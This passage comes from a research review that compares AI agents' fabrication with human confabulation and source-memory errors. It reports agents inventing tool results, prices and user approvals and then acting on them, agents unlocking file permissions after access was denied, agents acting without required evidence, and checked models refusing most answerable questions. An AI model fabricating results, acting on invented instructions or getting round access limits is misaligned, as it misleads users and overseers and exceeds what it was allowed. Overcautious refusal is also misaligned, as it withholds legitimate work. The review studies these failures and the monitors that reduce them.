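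Claude Opus 4.5 noticed between 9% and 35% of the inserted passages, depending on where they appeared, and never denied writing text that it had written. It therefore tended to accept other people's text as its own, the opposite of the mistake Ranjan and colleagues' models tended to make. This is a sensible default because text with the model's marker is nearly always the model's. A model that relies on the marker is wrong mainly in unusual cases, as are people who assume that an office contains books.

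The wording of the question strongly affected how often Opus 4.5 noticed passages inserted into its reasoning. Under the most favourable conditions it noticed 95% of them, so the lower rates don't show that it lacked the information needed to do so.

When Wang and colleagues inserted a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still claiming the inserted reply as its own. In another 4%, it noticed the insertion but went along with it. Whether the model noticed depended mainly on writing style, while whether it went back depended mainly on if the passage contradicted its usual preference. An agent might therefore correct an invented statement without recognising where it came from, or recognise the source and use the statement anyway.

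In more realistic sessions, models relied on clues that had little to do with authorship. Opus 4.5 did well on logs of programming work but was close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to say they had written a programming session if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied writing almost every programming session, including most of its own successful ones. In one set of logs, the test software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason for denying that it wrote the text, and removing them changed the results considerably.

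In a separate test, 14 models judged original and replaced replies in the same conversations, and Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 0.80. This means it would rate a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. So a model can have some ability to recognise its own text and still give the same answer to almost everything in another setting.

In ordinary work, nobody asks an agent who wrote its earlier steps. When Wang and colleagues asked models only to continue a conversation containing a replaced reply, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

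### A trace of what the model was going to say

A model might detect that it didn't choose a word by rereading the conversation and working out what it would probably have said. Or it might use a trace of what it was about to say, which would be closer to the traces of mental effort in the theory of human source monitoring.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can tell their own text from text they were given. Lindsey gave a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced it to answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually replied that it was an accident.

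Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but added the numerical pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity while it read the sentence. The model now often said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason. Sometimes it called its reason strange and took the claim back. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, nor did adding the "bread" pattern after the forced word. The timing suggests that the model was comparing the word with a trace of its internal activity from before it answered. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

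Lindsey changed the trace directly, so this is much stronger evidence than a pattern in the model's answers. It shows that a false trace can make a model claim a word it did not choose and invent an explanation. The experiment did not test the reverse error, in which a model treats its own guess as something it observed, and that error matters most for invented resources.

In a follow-up study, *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then inserted "Haggis is" at the start of its reply. The model could report that someone had inserted the opening. But when the researchers replaced its stored processing of the question with the processing of a request to describe haggis, it accepted the opening as its own. They could also make it disown a reply it had freely written, by replacing the stored processing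 with processing that didn't match the reply. For each of the eight topics they tried, this worked at one or more points in the reply.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found a less direct form of self-recognition. They measured how certain models were about the next token while reading answers to the same 20 questions. Each of five models was most certain when reading its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. Llama 3.1 70B did not show the effect before its developers trained it to act as an assistant.

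When a model responds differently to its own text, this may be closer to familiarity than to remembering. A model's own text consists mostly of words it had assigned high probability, and unsurprising text makes even an untrained assistant more certain about what comes next. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model's explicit reports about inserted text did not depend on its internal measure of surprise. A model could therefore respond differently to its own text without being able to identify the text as its own.

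The experiments tested older models on short, simple questions. They did not include sessions in which a model's own text alternates with files and tool results, so how these traces behave during an agent's work is unknown.

### Claiming text and giving it away

Models do worse when they have to recognise their own writing outside the conversation that produced it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) gave ten models texts that any of the ten might have written. Most of them rarely answered "yes" when asked whether a text was their own, and they did little better than chance when asked which of the ten had written it. *Know Thyself?* calls this a failure of self-recognition, but most of these models answered "no" so often that their accuracy alone reveals little about their ability.

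*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) reports that models are generally more likely to say they wrote a text when they judge it to be better, which resembles the preference for successful programming sessions.

A model's internal activity can contain information about whether it wrote a text, even if the model doesn't report it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained a simple program to read models' internal activity, and the program could reliably separate the models' own news summaries from summaries by people. Predictability alone doesn't explain this, because the human summaries were more predictable to Ministral-3 8B than its own. However, the program's success doesn't show that the models themselves use this information.

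Agents sometimes present a user's idea as their own. *XYEval* (2026) added misleading suggestions to users' requests and looked at how agents described those ideas as they worked. The share of cases in which an agent presented the idea as its own, with phrases such as "I think" or "My proposed fix", more than doubled in both models tested. This could be a source error, the reverse of externalising, in which the agent mistakes the user's idea for its own. It could also be ordinary language, because a programmer who agrees with a colleague's suggestion might call it "my proposed fix" without forgetting whose idea it was. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask the agent afterwards where the idea came from.

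### Instructions and results that nobody supplied

Users of Claude Code have reported more serious mistakes about sources. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking the agent to find the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent listed five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the errors. When Dwyer questioned this, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

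Young reports similar cases with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, while Claude Code was monitoring long training runs by itself. Between checks, it wrote messages that began with the label for a human speaker, then followed the instructions in them, including some to change how it monitored the run.

In these cases, the agent wrote an instruction and then treated it as the user's, which is an externalising error in its behaviour. The cause is less clear. In *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer blames the software around the model, which may have labelled the model's text as a user message. If so, the model read its context correctly when it attributed the instruction to Dwyer. But other people reported similar problems with different models and programs, often near the limit of the context window, so a fault in one program may not explain them all.

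Even if every label is right, the model could still mistake its own text for a user's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models' internal representation of who wrote a text depends largely on how the text sounds, even when its label shows otherwise. Models learn to write in users' voices during their initial training, so a model might mistake an approval it wrote in that style for a real one.

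Anthropic has since changed Claude Code so that notifications about background tasks include an explicit statement that no human input has occurred. According to the release notes, this prevents the agent from acting on made-up approvals. The change marks the source more clearly where agents had apparently been inventing one, but the notes include no figures on how well it works.

Claude Code has also reported tool results that no tool produced. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (Yurukusa, 2026) describes several public bug reports, including issue 63538, in which the model made up both tool output and a user instruction. The problem began when the agent sent several commands at once and one failed. The software cancelled the others, and their results came back empty. Opus 4.8 then sometimes wrote plausible results and continued as if the commands had run.

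*Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026) describes another case, in which a user asked for the price of a flight. The model quoted $891 per person before the search had returned anything, and the search then found a price of about $645. One user also checked a session's log and found no trace of a tool call the model said it had made. The model may have confused planning the call with making it, which involves a different source judgement.

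These reports are weaker evidence than the experiments. Yurukusa, who sells a handbook about such failures, is summarising other people's complaints, and users are more likely to report a dramatic mistake than an uneventful session. Some users said the problem went away when they returned to Opus 4.7, but nobody had compared the two models in a controlled test. A researcher could do so by cancelling commands at random and counting how often each model reports a result anyway. The researcher could also include a clear cancellation notice in only some of the empty results, to test whether the model overlooks the missing source or has no marker showing that the command was cancelled.

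## Do agents invent things because they fail to check what they retrieve?

In the strategic retrieval account, a cue brings a memory to mind automatically, and confabulating patients accept it without checking. An agent's tool call is a little like the cue, and the result is a little like the memory. If agents fabricate for the same reason as these patients, they should do it more often after a faulty result that looks plausible than after an obvious failure. Adding a check should also reduce fabrication, and removing one should increase it. If the old gap-filling theory is right, agents should instead fabricate most when a tool returns nothing.

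### Breaking tools on purpose

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran an experiment that bears on all of these predictions. They set up a working environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and wrote 30 tasks for it. The minimum number of tool calls needed ranged from two to seven, depending on the task. Every task had a known answer and a second way to reach it. In each run, one tool call failed in one of nine ways. With some faults, a repeated call had a 50% chance of working, while others persisted however often the agent tried.

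Four agents attempted the tasks: two Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 5.5 checked their final answers against the known ones. It labelled an answer "fabricated" if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value, and an "honest failure" if the agent said the data were unavailable or gave no result. The table shows the outcomes of the 2,100 runs with a fault, averaged over the four agents.

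| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data returned, with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program stopped with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
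| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| All faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Partial data led to fabrication far more often than any other fault, and the true effect may be larger. The fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example because the result had only one row. If all the fabricated answers came from runs that lost data, the fabrication rate in those runs was about 56%.

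Fabrication rates also differed between agents. The smaller Llama fabricated in 25.9% of runs, the larger one in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%. Haiku got almost as many tasks right as DeepSeek (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent that does well on the tasks won't necessarily report its failures honestly.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model in determining whether a run ends in fabrication. The fault explained 6.1% of the variation and the model 3.8%, so most of the variation had other causes.

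### How $48,750 became $32,000

In one run, an agent had to report a company's total revenue. The tool returned only half of the rows, with no error message. The agent added up those rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the real total was $48,750.

The agent correctly added up the rows it had, but "across all rows" was false because it had not established that it had them all. Counting the rows another way should have revealed the problem.

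Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives them, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on them. The researchers contrast this with another explanation, in which an agent keeps repeating a failed call, runs short of steps and makes something up.

Agents fabricated less often when they retried more, which counts against that explanation. Across the persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%. Agents that repeated it once or not at all fabricated in 20.7%.

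This comparison probably makes retrying look more helpful than it is. Runs in which a tool returned partial data produced no error, so they fall in the low-retry group and raise its average fabrication rate. Without them, that group's rate would be about 15% instead of 20.7%. When a tool refused access, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs, however often they retried.

In 554 of 609 runs with partial or corrupted data, agents repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The tool returned the same damaged data each time, so repeating the call would not have exposed the fault. Agents would have had to compare the data with another source to find it.

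The nine faults differ in many ways besides plausibility, so Kaynar and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They made the same call fail in the same task and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they got misleading partial data, 19.8% when they got a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when they got a message that the data were unavailable. This is the best evidence for the first prediction. The difference between partial data and the "unavailable" message was large for DeepSeek (25% and 0%) but small for the smaller Llama (37% and 33%).

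### Removing and adding checks

Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before each action to see what happens with less checking. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with increases for every agent and every fault. With partial data, it rose from 38% to 52%.

The share of correct answers stayed almost the same, at 45.5%, so removing the reasoning mainly replaced honest failures with fabricated answers. We would expect this if reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. Similarly, people accept more false combinations of words they have studied when they have to answer quickly. But written reasoning has other uses, such as keeping track of the task, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

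An instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value lowered fabrication to 13.7%. It helped most when the tool gave an explicit error. When permission was denied, for example, the rate fell from 15% to 6%. When the tool returned partial data, the rate stayed about the same (38% without the instruction and 40% with it), presumably because an agent that hasn't noticed anything missing has no reason to think the instruction applies.

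The strongest intervention used a second, more capable model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) as a monitor. The monitor followed the agent's work after an error and could send it corrections. Before the agent submitted an answer, ordinary code checked whether the main values appeared in any tool result and recalculated some totals. The monitor then checked whether the answer addressed the original question. If an answer failed, the agent could revise it once.

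With the monitor, fabrication fell to 10.8% and correct answers rose to 56.3%. Haiku was an exception, because its correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points even though its fabrication fell by 6.9. An early version of the monitor only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. Comparing answers with tool results therefore seems to work much better than asking a model for a general opinion.

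The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It activated only after an error, and in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs it never acted.

Kaynar and colleagues also let the agents change a file's permissions, which the environment normally prevented. DeepSeek's share of correct answers after a denial of permission then rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smaller Llama reached only 4.2%. An obvious failure can therefore lead a capable agent to look for a way around it, although the owner of a locked file may not want an agent to unlock it.

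### A gap or a plausible substitute

Most confabulating patients admit they can't remember a random day in 1985, but many give a false account of yesterday. Similarly, the agents fabricated about half as often after an empty result or a denial as after partial data.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper difference. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as a bank balance, from fictional company systems, and made every tool call return something unusable. The main results cover 688 questions. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model gave a value without a warning or invented a reason for not giving one, such as a privacy policy. The table shows the results under a typical set of instructions.

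| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Error status (server error or timeout) | 0.0% |
| Success status, text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Success status, empty result | 8.1% |
| Success status, required field missing | 14.0% |
| Success status, value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Success status, garbled value | 23.3% |
| Success status, value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

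Some of these answers contain no invention. Sethi and colleagues also count repeating the unusable text as fabrication, for example when the model gives a string of garbled characters as a bank balance. The model has clearly failed to check the string, but the string came from the tool.

Cut-off data were among the least risky faults in Sethi and colleagues' experiment and the most risky in Kaynar and colleagues'. This is probably because the cut removed the one value the user wanted in the first experiment, but usually left rows that the agent could still add up in the second. Agents seem to go wrong most often when the remaining data yield a plausible answer. This fits the idea that confabulation needs a plausible substitute as well as a gap, though the evidence from patients for this idea is uncertain.

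An error status signals the failure and also leaves the agent with no data to use. The test that varied only the returned data helps to separate these two effects. Fabrication rose by 3.8 points when the error status was replaced by an empty result with no error signal, and by another 15.4 points when the empty result was replaced by partial data. In that experiment, at least, the plausible data mattered more than the missing error signal.

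Real tools often return incomplete data. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examined 15 tools in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents, and found that missing data or fields were the most common problem. The audit was meant to illustrate such failures and doesn't show how often they affect an agent's work.

### Confabulation or ordinary inference?

The agent that reported $32,000 may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from incomplete evidence, like a bookkeeper who adds up half a ledger believing it to be complete. The bookkeeper's total would be wrong, but nobody would call it confabulation.

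The monitor's results suggest that many of the errors with partial data were of this kind. One version of the monitor used only code to check the final answer for values that no tool had returned and totals that didn't match the data. With partial data, fabrication did not fall (38.3% before and 40.7% after). The code apparently flagged little because the answers followed from the rows the agents had received. For the other eight faults together, fabrication fell from about 13% to 8%. The experiment's highest fabrication rate, the one for partial data, may therefore come largely from the errors that least resemble a patient's false memories.

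These errors have a closer parallel in healthy people. People who remember books in an office that had none are relying on an expectation that is usually right. An agent that assumes a tool has returned the whole table is relying on a similar expectation. It also reports an inference as an observation, which fits psychologists' definition of a reality monitoring error even if the inference was reasonable.

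Fabrication after a denial is harder to explain this way, because the agent got no data from the failed call. But it may have found a wrong or outdated figure elsewhere, and the label "fabricated" covers any wrong value. Some of these answers could be ordinary mistakes that the agent would have made even without a fault.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. It would add a line such as "rows 1 to 25 of 50" to half of the partial results and leave the other half looking complete. An agent that still reported a total "across all rows" despite this line would have failed to check information in front of it. If the line prevented most of these errors, the agents had mainly lacked information.

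The choice of agents also limits the conclusions. Both Llama 3.1 models date from 2024 and are far behind current agents. The other two averaged about 12% fabrication, but they differed so much that their average is weak evidence about a newer model. Even DeepSeek, the most reliable of the four, fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

### Agents that notice a problem and answer anyway

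A check is useful only if the agent acts on the result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested this with a catalogue of 400 records. Agents had to ask an online service how many records met two or three conditions, but the service was faulty. It might, for example, ignore one of the conditions, and it gave no sign of an error when it returned a wrong number.

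Seven open models reported a wrong number in 74.0% of these runs. Among three newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 59.0%, GPT-5.6 Terra in 62.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 89.4%. These answers are not fabrications in the sense used here, because the agents had received the numbers they reported, but the experiment shows what agents do after a check has failed.

The check compares a total with the sum of its parts. Suppose 120 records concern mice, and 30 of those mice are female. The counts for female mice and other mice should add up to 120. If the service ignores sex, it returns 120 for each group. Those add up to 240, so at least one count must be wrong.

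Dip and colleagues had software run this check and warn the agent when a number failed it. The open models still gave a wrong number in 70.1% of runs. The warning did affect many of the answers, since 40% of the wrong ones mentioned it and the models' average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 when the service worked. When the instructions also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell to 18.2%. When the software withheld the suspect number, they fell to 1.7%.

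The newer models varied. A warning alone cut Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but Luna's rose slightly, from 59.0% to 63.2%.

Psychologists, following Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, distinguish monitoring (judging how well one's own memory or thinking is working) from control (acting on that judgement). *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and stresses that monitoring helps only when it is linked to control. An agent that mentions a warning but reports the number anyway has a problem with control, unlike a patient who never checks. Training that rewards guesses more than admissions of ignorance may be one cause of this problem.

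Checking can also make agents too cautious. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the arithmetic check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%. But when the service was working, their correct answers fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most questions. Similarly, the review of skill names led models to reject real and invented names alike.

The same concern applies to the most successful instruction that Sethi and colleagues tried. It required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and it cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. An instruction to verify the result that didn't require this line cut them only to 6.54%. Giving the model an explicit way to report failure seems to help. But every tool call in this experiment failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have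 had a perfect score. The test also needs working tools to show whether the model can distinguish successful calls from failed ones.

### Acting without the required record

Agents can also act without the evidence they need. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, gave agents tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent must confirm that the charge is a duplicate. In 43 of the tasks, they made one decisive record unavailable and left everything else the same. They tested three agents, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash.

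Withholding the record made the agents 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of cases. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record. It is unclear from the logs whether they noticed before acting that the record was missing.

In 22 of the tasks, Lin and colleagues also changed a record so that it ruled out the action. This made agents 54.5 to 70.0 points less likely to act. A record that rules out the action therefore seems to stop agents more reliably than a missing record, though the comparison covers fewer tasks.

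In another version, the person making the request said that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory. The agents acted less often, in 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 tasks instead of 23, 20 and 23, even though the claim might seem to make acting more reasonable. Perhaps the claim drew attention to the missing record, or made the agents suspicious. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect.

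The experiment is good evidence that agents fail to complete a required check, but much weaker evidence that they invent its result. An agent that issues a refund has not necessarily claimed to have seen the missing record. It may have judged that the other records were enough. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict the comparison with patients who say "I don't know", though they seem to.

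Stronger models also skip checks. In Lin and colleagues' main test, which withheld nothing, many agents acted before gathering the required evidence. On single-action tasks, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did this in 38.8% of the runs in which it acted, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did so in 45.8%. When agents gathered the evidence first, they carried out the action correctly at least 93.2% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and software.

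### Familiar names and "I can't answer"

Researchers have found something in language models a little like the feeling of rightness that may lead patients to accept a false memory unchecked. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified patterns of internal activity that indicate whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. By changing these patterns, the researchers could make a model refuse to answer questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't.

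Later experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, showed how this may work:

1. A question from a user activates patterns that push the model towards saying it can't answer. These are on by default.
2. An unfamiliar name leaves them on and strengthens them. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other patterns that suppress the "can't answer" ones, and the model answers "Basketball".

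When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" patterns for the question about Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. It had no more information than before, but whatever normally stopped it from guessing no longer did.

The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" patterns were active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these patterns strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked the same question about a less familiar researcher.

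These experiments changed the suspected cause directly, which makes them stronger evidence than the model's answers alone. But the changes had to be large compared with the model's normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" patterns also did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, so this explanation is incomplete.

The parallel with the feeling of rightness is also imperfect. That feeling concerns a memory the person has already retrieved, while the model's patterns respond to the name in the question before the model has produced an answer. They are closer to what psychologists call a feeling of knowing, the sense that one could recall something if one tried. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) notes that this feeling depends partly on how familiar the cue is, so a familiar name can mislead people too.

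Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied how well models judge whether they can answer a question. Training seven open models on new facts improved the answers of all seven, but made six of them worse at distinguishing questions they could answer from those they couldn't. Fu and colleagues do not claim that models make these judgements the way humans do.

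Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at how ten open models decide whether to answer. Just before a model writes its first word, they compared the scores it gives to possible next tokens:

margin = (highest score for a token that begins an answer) − (highest score for a token that begins an admission such as "I don't know")

A positive margin means that the model will probably answer. On questions with no answer, the margin was zero or higher in 27% of cases on average. The parts of the model that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

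This looks like a check that comes too late. Strengthening it made the models more cautious, as a warning about false word combinations did for the students in Reinitz and colleagues' study. When Nguyen and colleagues moderately amplified the parts that favoured abstaining, wrongly answered questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but wrongly refused ones rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small program trained to read the activity of the same parts did better, cutting wrong refusals to 12.7% and making more accurate decisions overall. That activity therefore contained useful information that the models did not fully use.

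Familiarity doesn't explain every invention. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists and found that they made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. In one GPT setting, the error rate fell from 13.52% to 8.20%. The errors seemed to come from specific associations, such as a scientist's link with a certain university or award. This doesn't rule out the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which affects whether the model answers at all, not which name it chooses. In the Karpathy example, the familiar name may have allowed the model to answer, and an association with image recognition may have determined what it said.

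None of these experiments used tool results. To test whether their findings apply to agents, researchers could ask an agent for a detail from a missing file, such as a version number, using a famous project in half the tasks and an obscure one in the other half. If familiarity also suppresses "I can't answer" in agents, they should invent the detail more often for the famous project. The researchers would have to exclude details the model already knew.

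### Is checking a measurable analogue?

Checking meets the first two conditions for a measurable analogue. Researchers can vary it, and fabrication rose when they removed written reasoning and fell when they added a monitor. Checking only partly meets the third condition, ruling out rival explanations. A general loss of ability can't explain why removing the reasoning increased fabrication, because the agents got as many tasks right as before. But written reasoning does more than check results, and the monitor was a stronger model that also gave advice. A cleaner test would add or remove a single check, with both working and broken tools.

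The plausibility of a faulty result also meets the first two conditions. In the same tasks, partial data caused about twice as much fabrication as a denial did, and people likewise accept a false statement more readily when it is close to the truth. The evidence for the third condition is weaker, because many of the wrong answers after partial data may be ordinary inferences. The effect is real and helps predict errors, but it matches the mistakes of healthy people better than those of confabulating patients.

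Missing information alone does not predict whether an agent will invent something. Agents were usually honest when a tool reported an error, as most patients are when they have no memory to draw on, but they often went ahead with an action when a record was absent. The gap-filling theory also predicts poorly, since agents fabricated less after an empty result than after partial data.

The known-entity mechanism has the most direct causal evidence, but that evidence covers only questions that a model answers from its weights. The mechanism may help explain why an agent describes a familiar project's files without opening them. It can't explain the $32,000 total, which came from rows the agent had read.

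## Do goals and rewards push agents to fill gaps?

Some agents mention a warning about a doubtful number and then report the number anyway, so poor checking can't explain all their errors. People also make false reports because they want something to be true, because somebody insists on an answer, or because answering is rewarded more than admitting ignorance. These influences often occur together. A witness may want a suspect convicted, face an officer who won't accept "I don't know", and receive praise for a clear statement. Psychologists have separated these influences in experiments with healthy people.

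### Crediting good news to the better source

*Source memory, wishful thinking, and emotion* (Laffin, 2024) describes a 2005 experiment by Gordon, Franklin and Beck that tested whether wishes affect people's memory for sources. People studied positive, negative and neutral predictions, each from one of two fictional psychics, and learned that only one was reliable. Later they saw the predictions again and had to say which psychic had made each one. They tended to attribute positive predictions to the reliable psychic and negative ones to the unreliable psychic.

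This may be a bias in guessing rather than a change in memory. Someone who has forgotten who made a prediction has to guess, and a wish could influence the guess just as an expectation can.

Expectation could produce the result even without a wish. In a 2003 study by Cook, Marsh and Hicks, people learned that a man called Mark was unhappy, divorced and out of work, while another called Geoff was more fortunate. They tended to attribute the negative behaviours on a list to Mark and the positive ones to Geoff, though they presumably had no stake in either man's life. Similarly, an optimist might expect good predictions to come true more often, and so credit them to the reliable psychic. A stricter experiment would use predictions that are good news for some people and bad news for others, such as a football result.

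### Witnesses who have to answer

Ackil and Zaragoza published the first experiment on forced confabulation in 1998. They showed children and college students nine minutes of a film and then asked them questions, including some about things that were not in the film. One group had to answer every question, guessing when in doubt, while the other was told to answer only when certain. After a delay, they asked whether people had seen each detail in the film or only discussed it in the interview. People who had been made to guess sometimes remembered seeing what they had invented, and children did so more than college students.

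The people who guessed presumably knew at first that they were guessing. The false memory came later, when they made an externalising error by mistaking their own answer for part of the film.

An interviewer's approval makes this error more likely. In later experiments by Zaragoza and colleagues, the interviewer either confirmed invented answers ("That's right") or responded neutrally ("O.K."). A week later, people whose answers were confirmed had more false memories of what they had invented and were more confident about them.

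People can also come to remember a whole event they were forced to invent. Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) showed people a scene in which a camp counsellor loses her balance and falls. An interviewer told them a prank had caused the fall and made them say who played it and how. After one week there was little reliable evidence of false memories. After eight weeks many people remembered the prank as real, including some who had rejected it at one week. Chrobak and Zaragoza later suggested that an invention lasts when it helps explain something the person saw.

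*Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) combined 25 comparisons from 12 studies. The average effect was 0.61 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person from the forced group would have reported more invented details than a randomly chosen person from the control group about two times in three.

The effect size was 1.12 when researchers compared forced and control items within the same people, but only 0.32 when they compared separate groups, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Some of the effect may come from the questions themselves, since asking about the logo on a robber's plain shirt suggests that it had one.

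In some studies, one group had to answer, while another could say "I don't know". Inventions that the second group volunteered were more likely to reappear in a later test than those the first group was forced to make. Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that voluntary inventions contain more of the detail that makes a memory seem real. People may also volunteer only the guesses they already find convincing. Pressure to respond produces more inventions, but people don't necessarily believe them more firmly.

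### The freedom to say nothing

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, measured what people gain from being allowed to withhold an answer. They gave 71 students 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The students first had to answer every question and rate their confidence, and then took the test again with the option to leave questions blank. They earned one shekel for each right answer, while some lost one shekel for each wrong answer and others lost ten.

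| | Every answer required | Free to withhold, errors cost 1 | Free to withhold, errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of given answers that were right | 46.7% | 76.4% | 88.1% |
| Recall: share of all questions answered correctly | 46.7% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Multiple choice: share of given answers that were right | 63.5% | 84.4% | 91.1% |
| Multiple choice: share of all questions answered correctly | 63.5% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

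When students were free to withhold answers, the ones they gave were much more reliable, but they also held back some right ones. The larger penalty made them even more careful. It also reduced the share of questions answered correctly from 44.6% to 39.1%, averaged over both kinds of test, after Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for the fact that the students who faced it had done better in the first round. Without that adjustment, the larger penalty appeared not to reduce recall.

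Answering pays only if a student is more than 50% sure when an error costs one shekel, or more than about 91% sure when it costs ten. The students' choices implied average cutoffs of 61% and 84%, so they were more cautious when the penalty was higher, but the difference was smaller than the payments justified.

Letting people withhold answers makes them more reliable only if they can tell which of their answers are likely to be right. In Koriat and Goldsmith's simulations, when confidence was unrelated to accuracy, withholding answers reduced the number of right answers without making the remaining ones more reliable. For example, many people are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so permission to leave that question blank won't help them.

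### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models are like students who must answer every question. They asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

Their argument concerns how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

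- for answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- for saying "I don't know": 0

Guessing can therefore never lower the expected score, however small p is. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2), so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

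The table shows the expected score for answering at different penalties. "I don't know" always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Error costs 1 (t = 0.5) | Error costs 3 (t = 0.75) | Error costs 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

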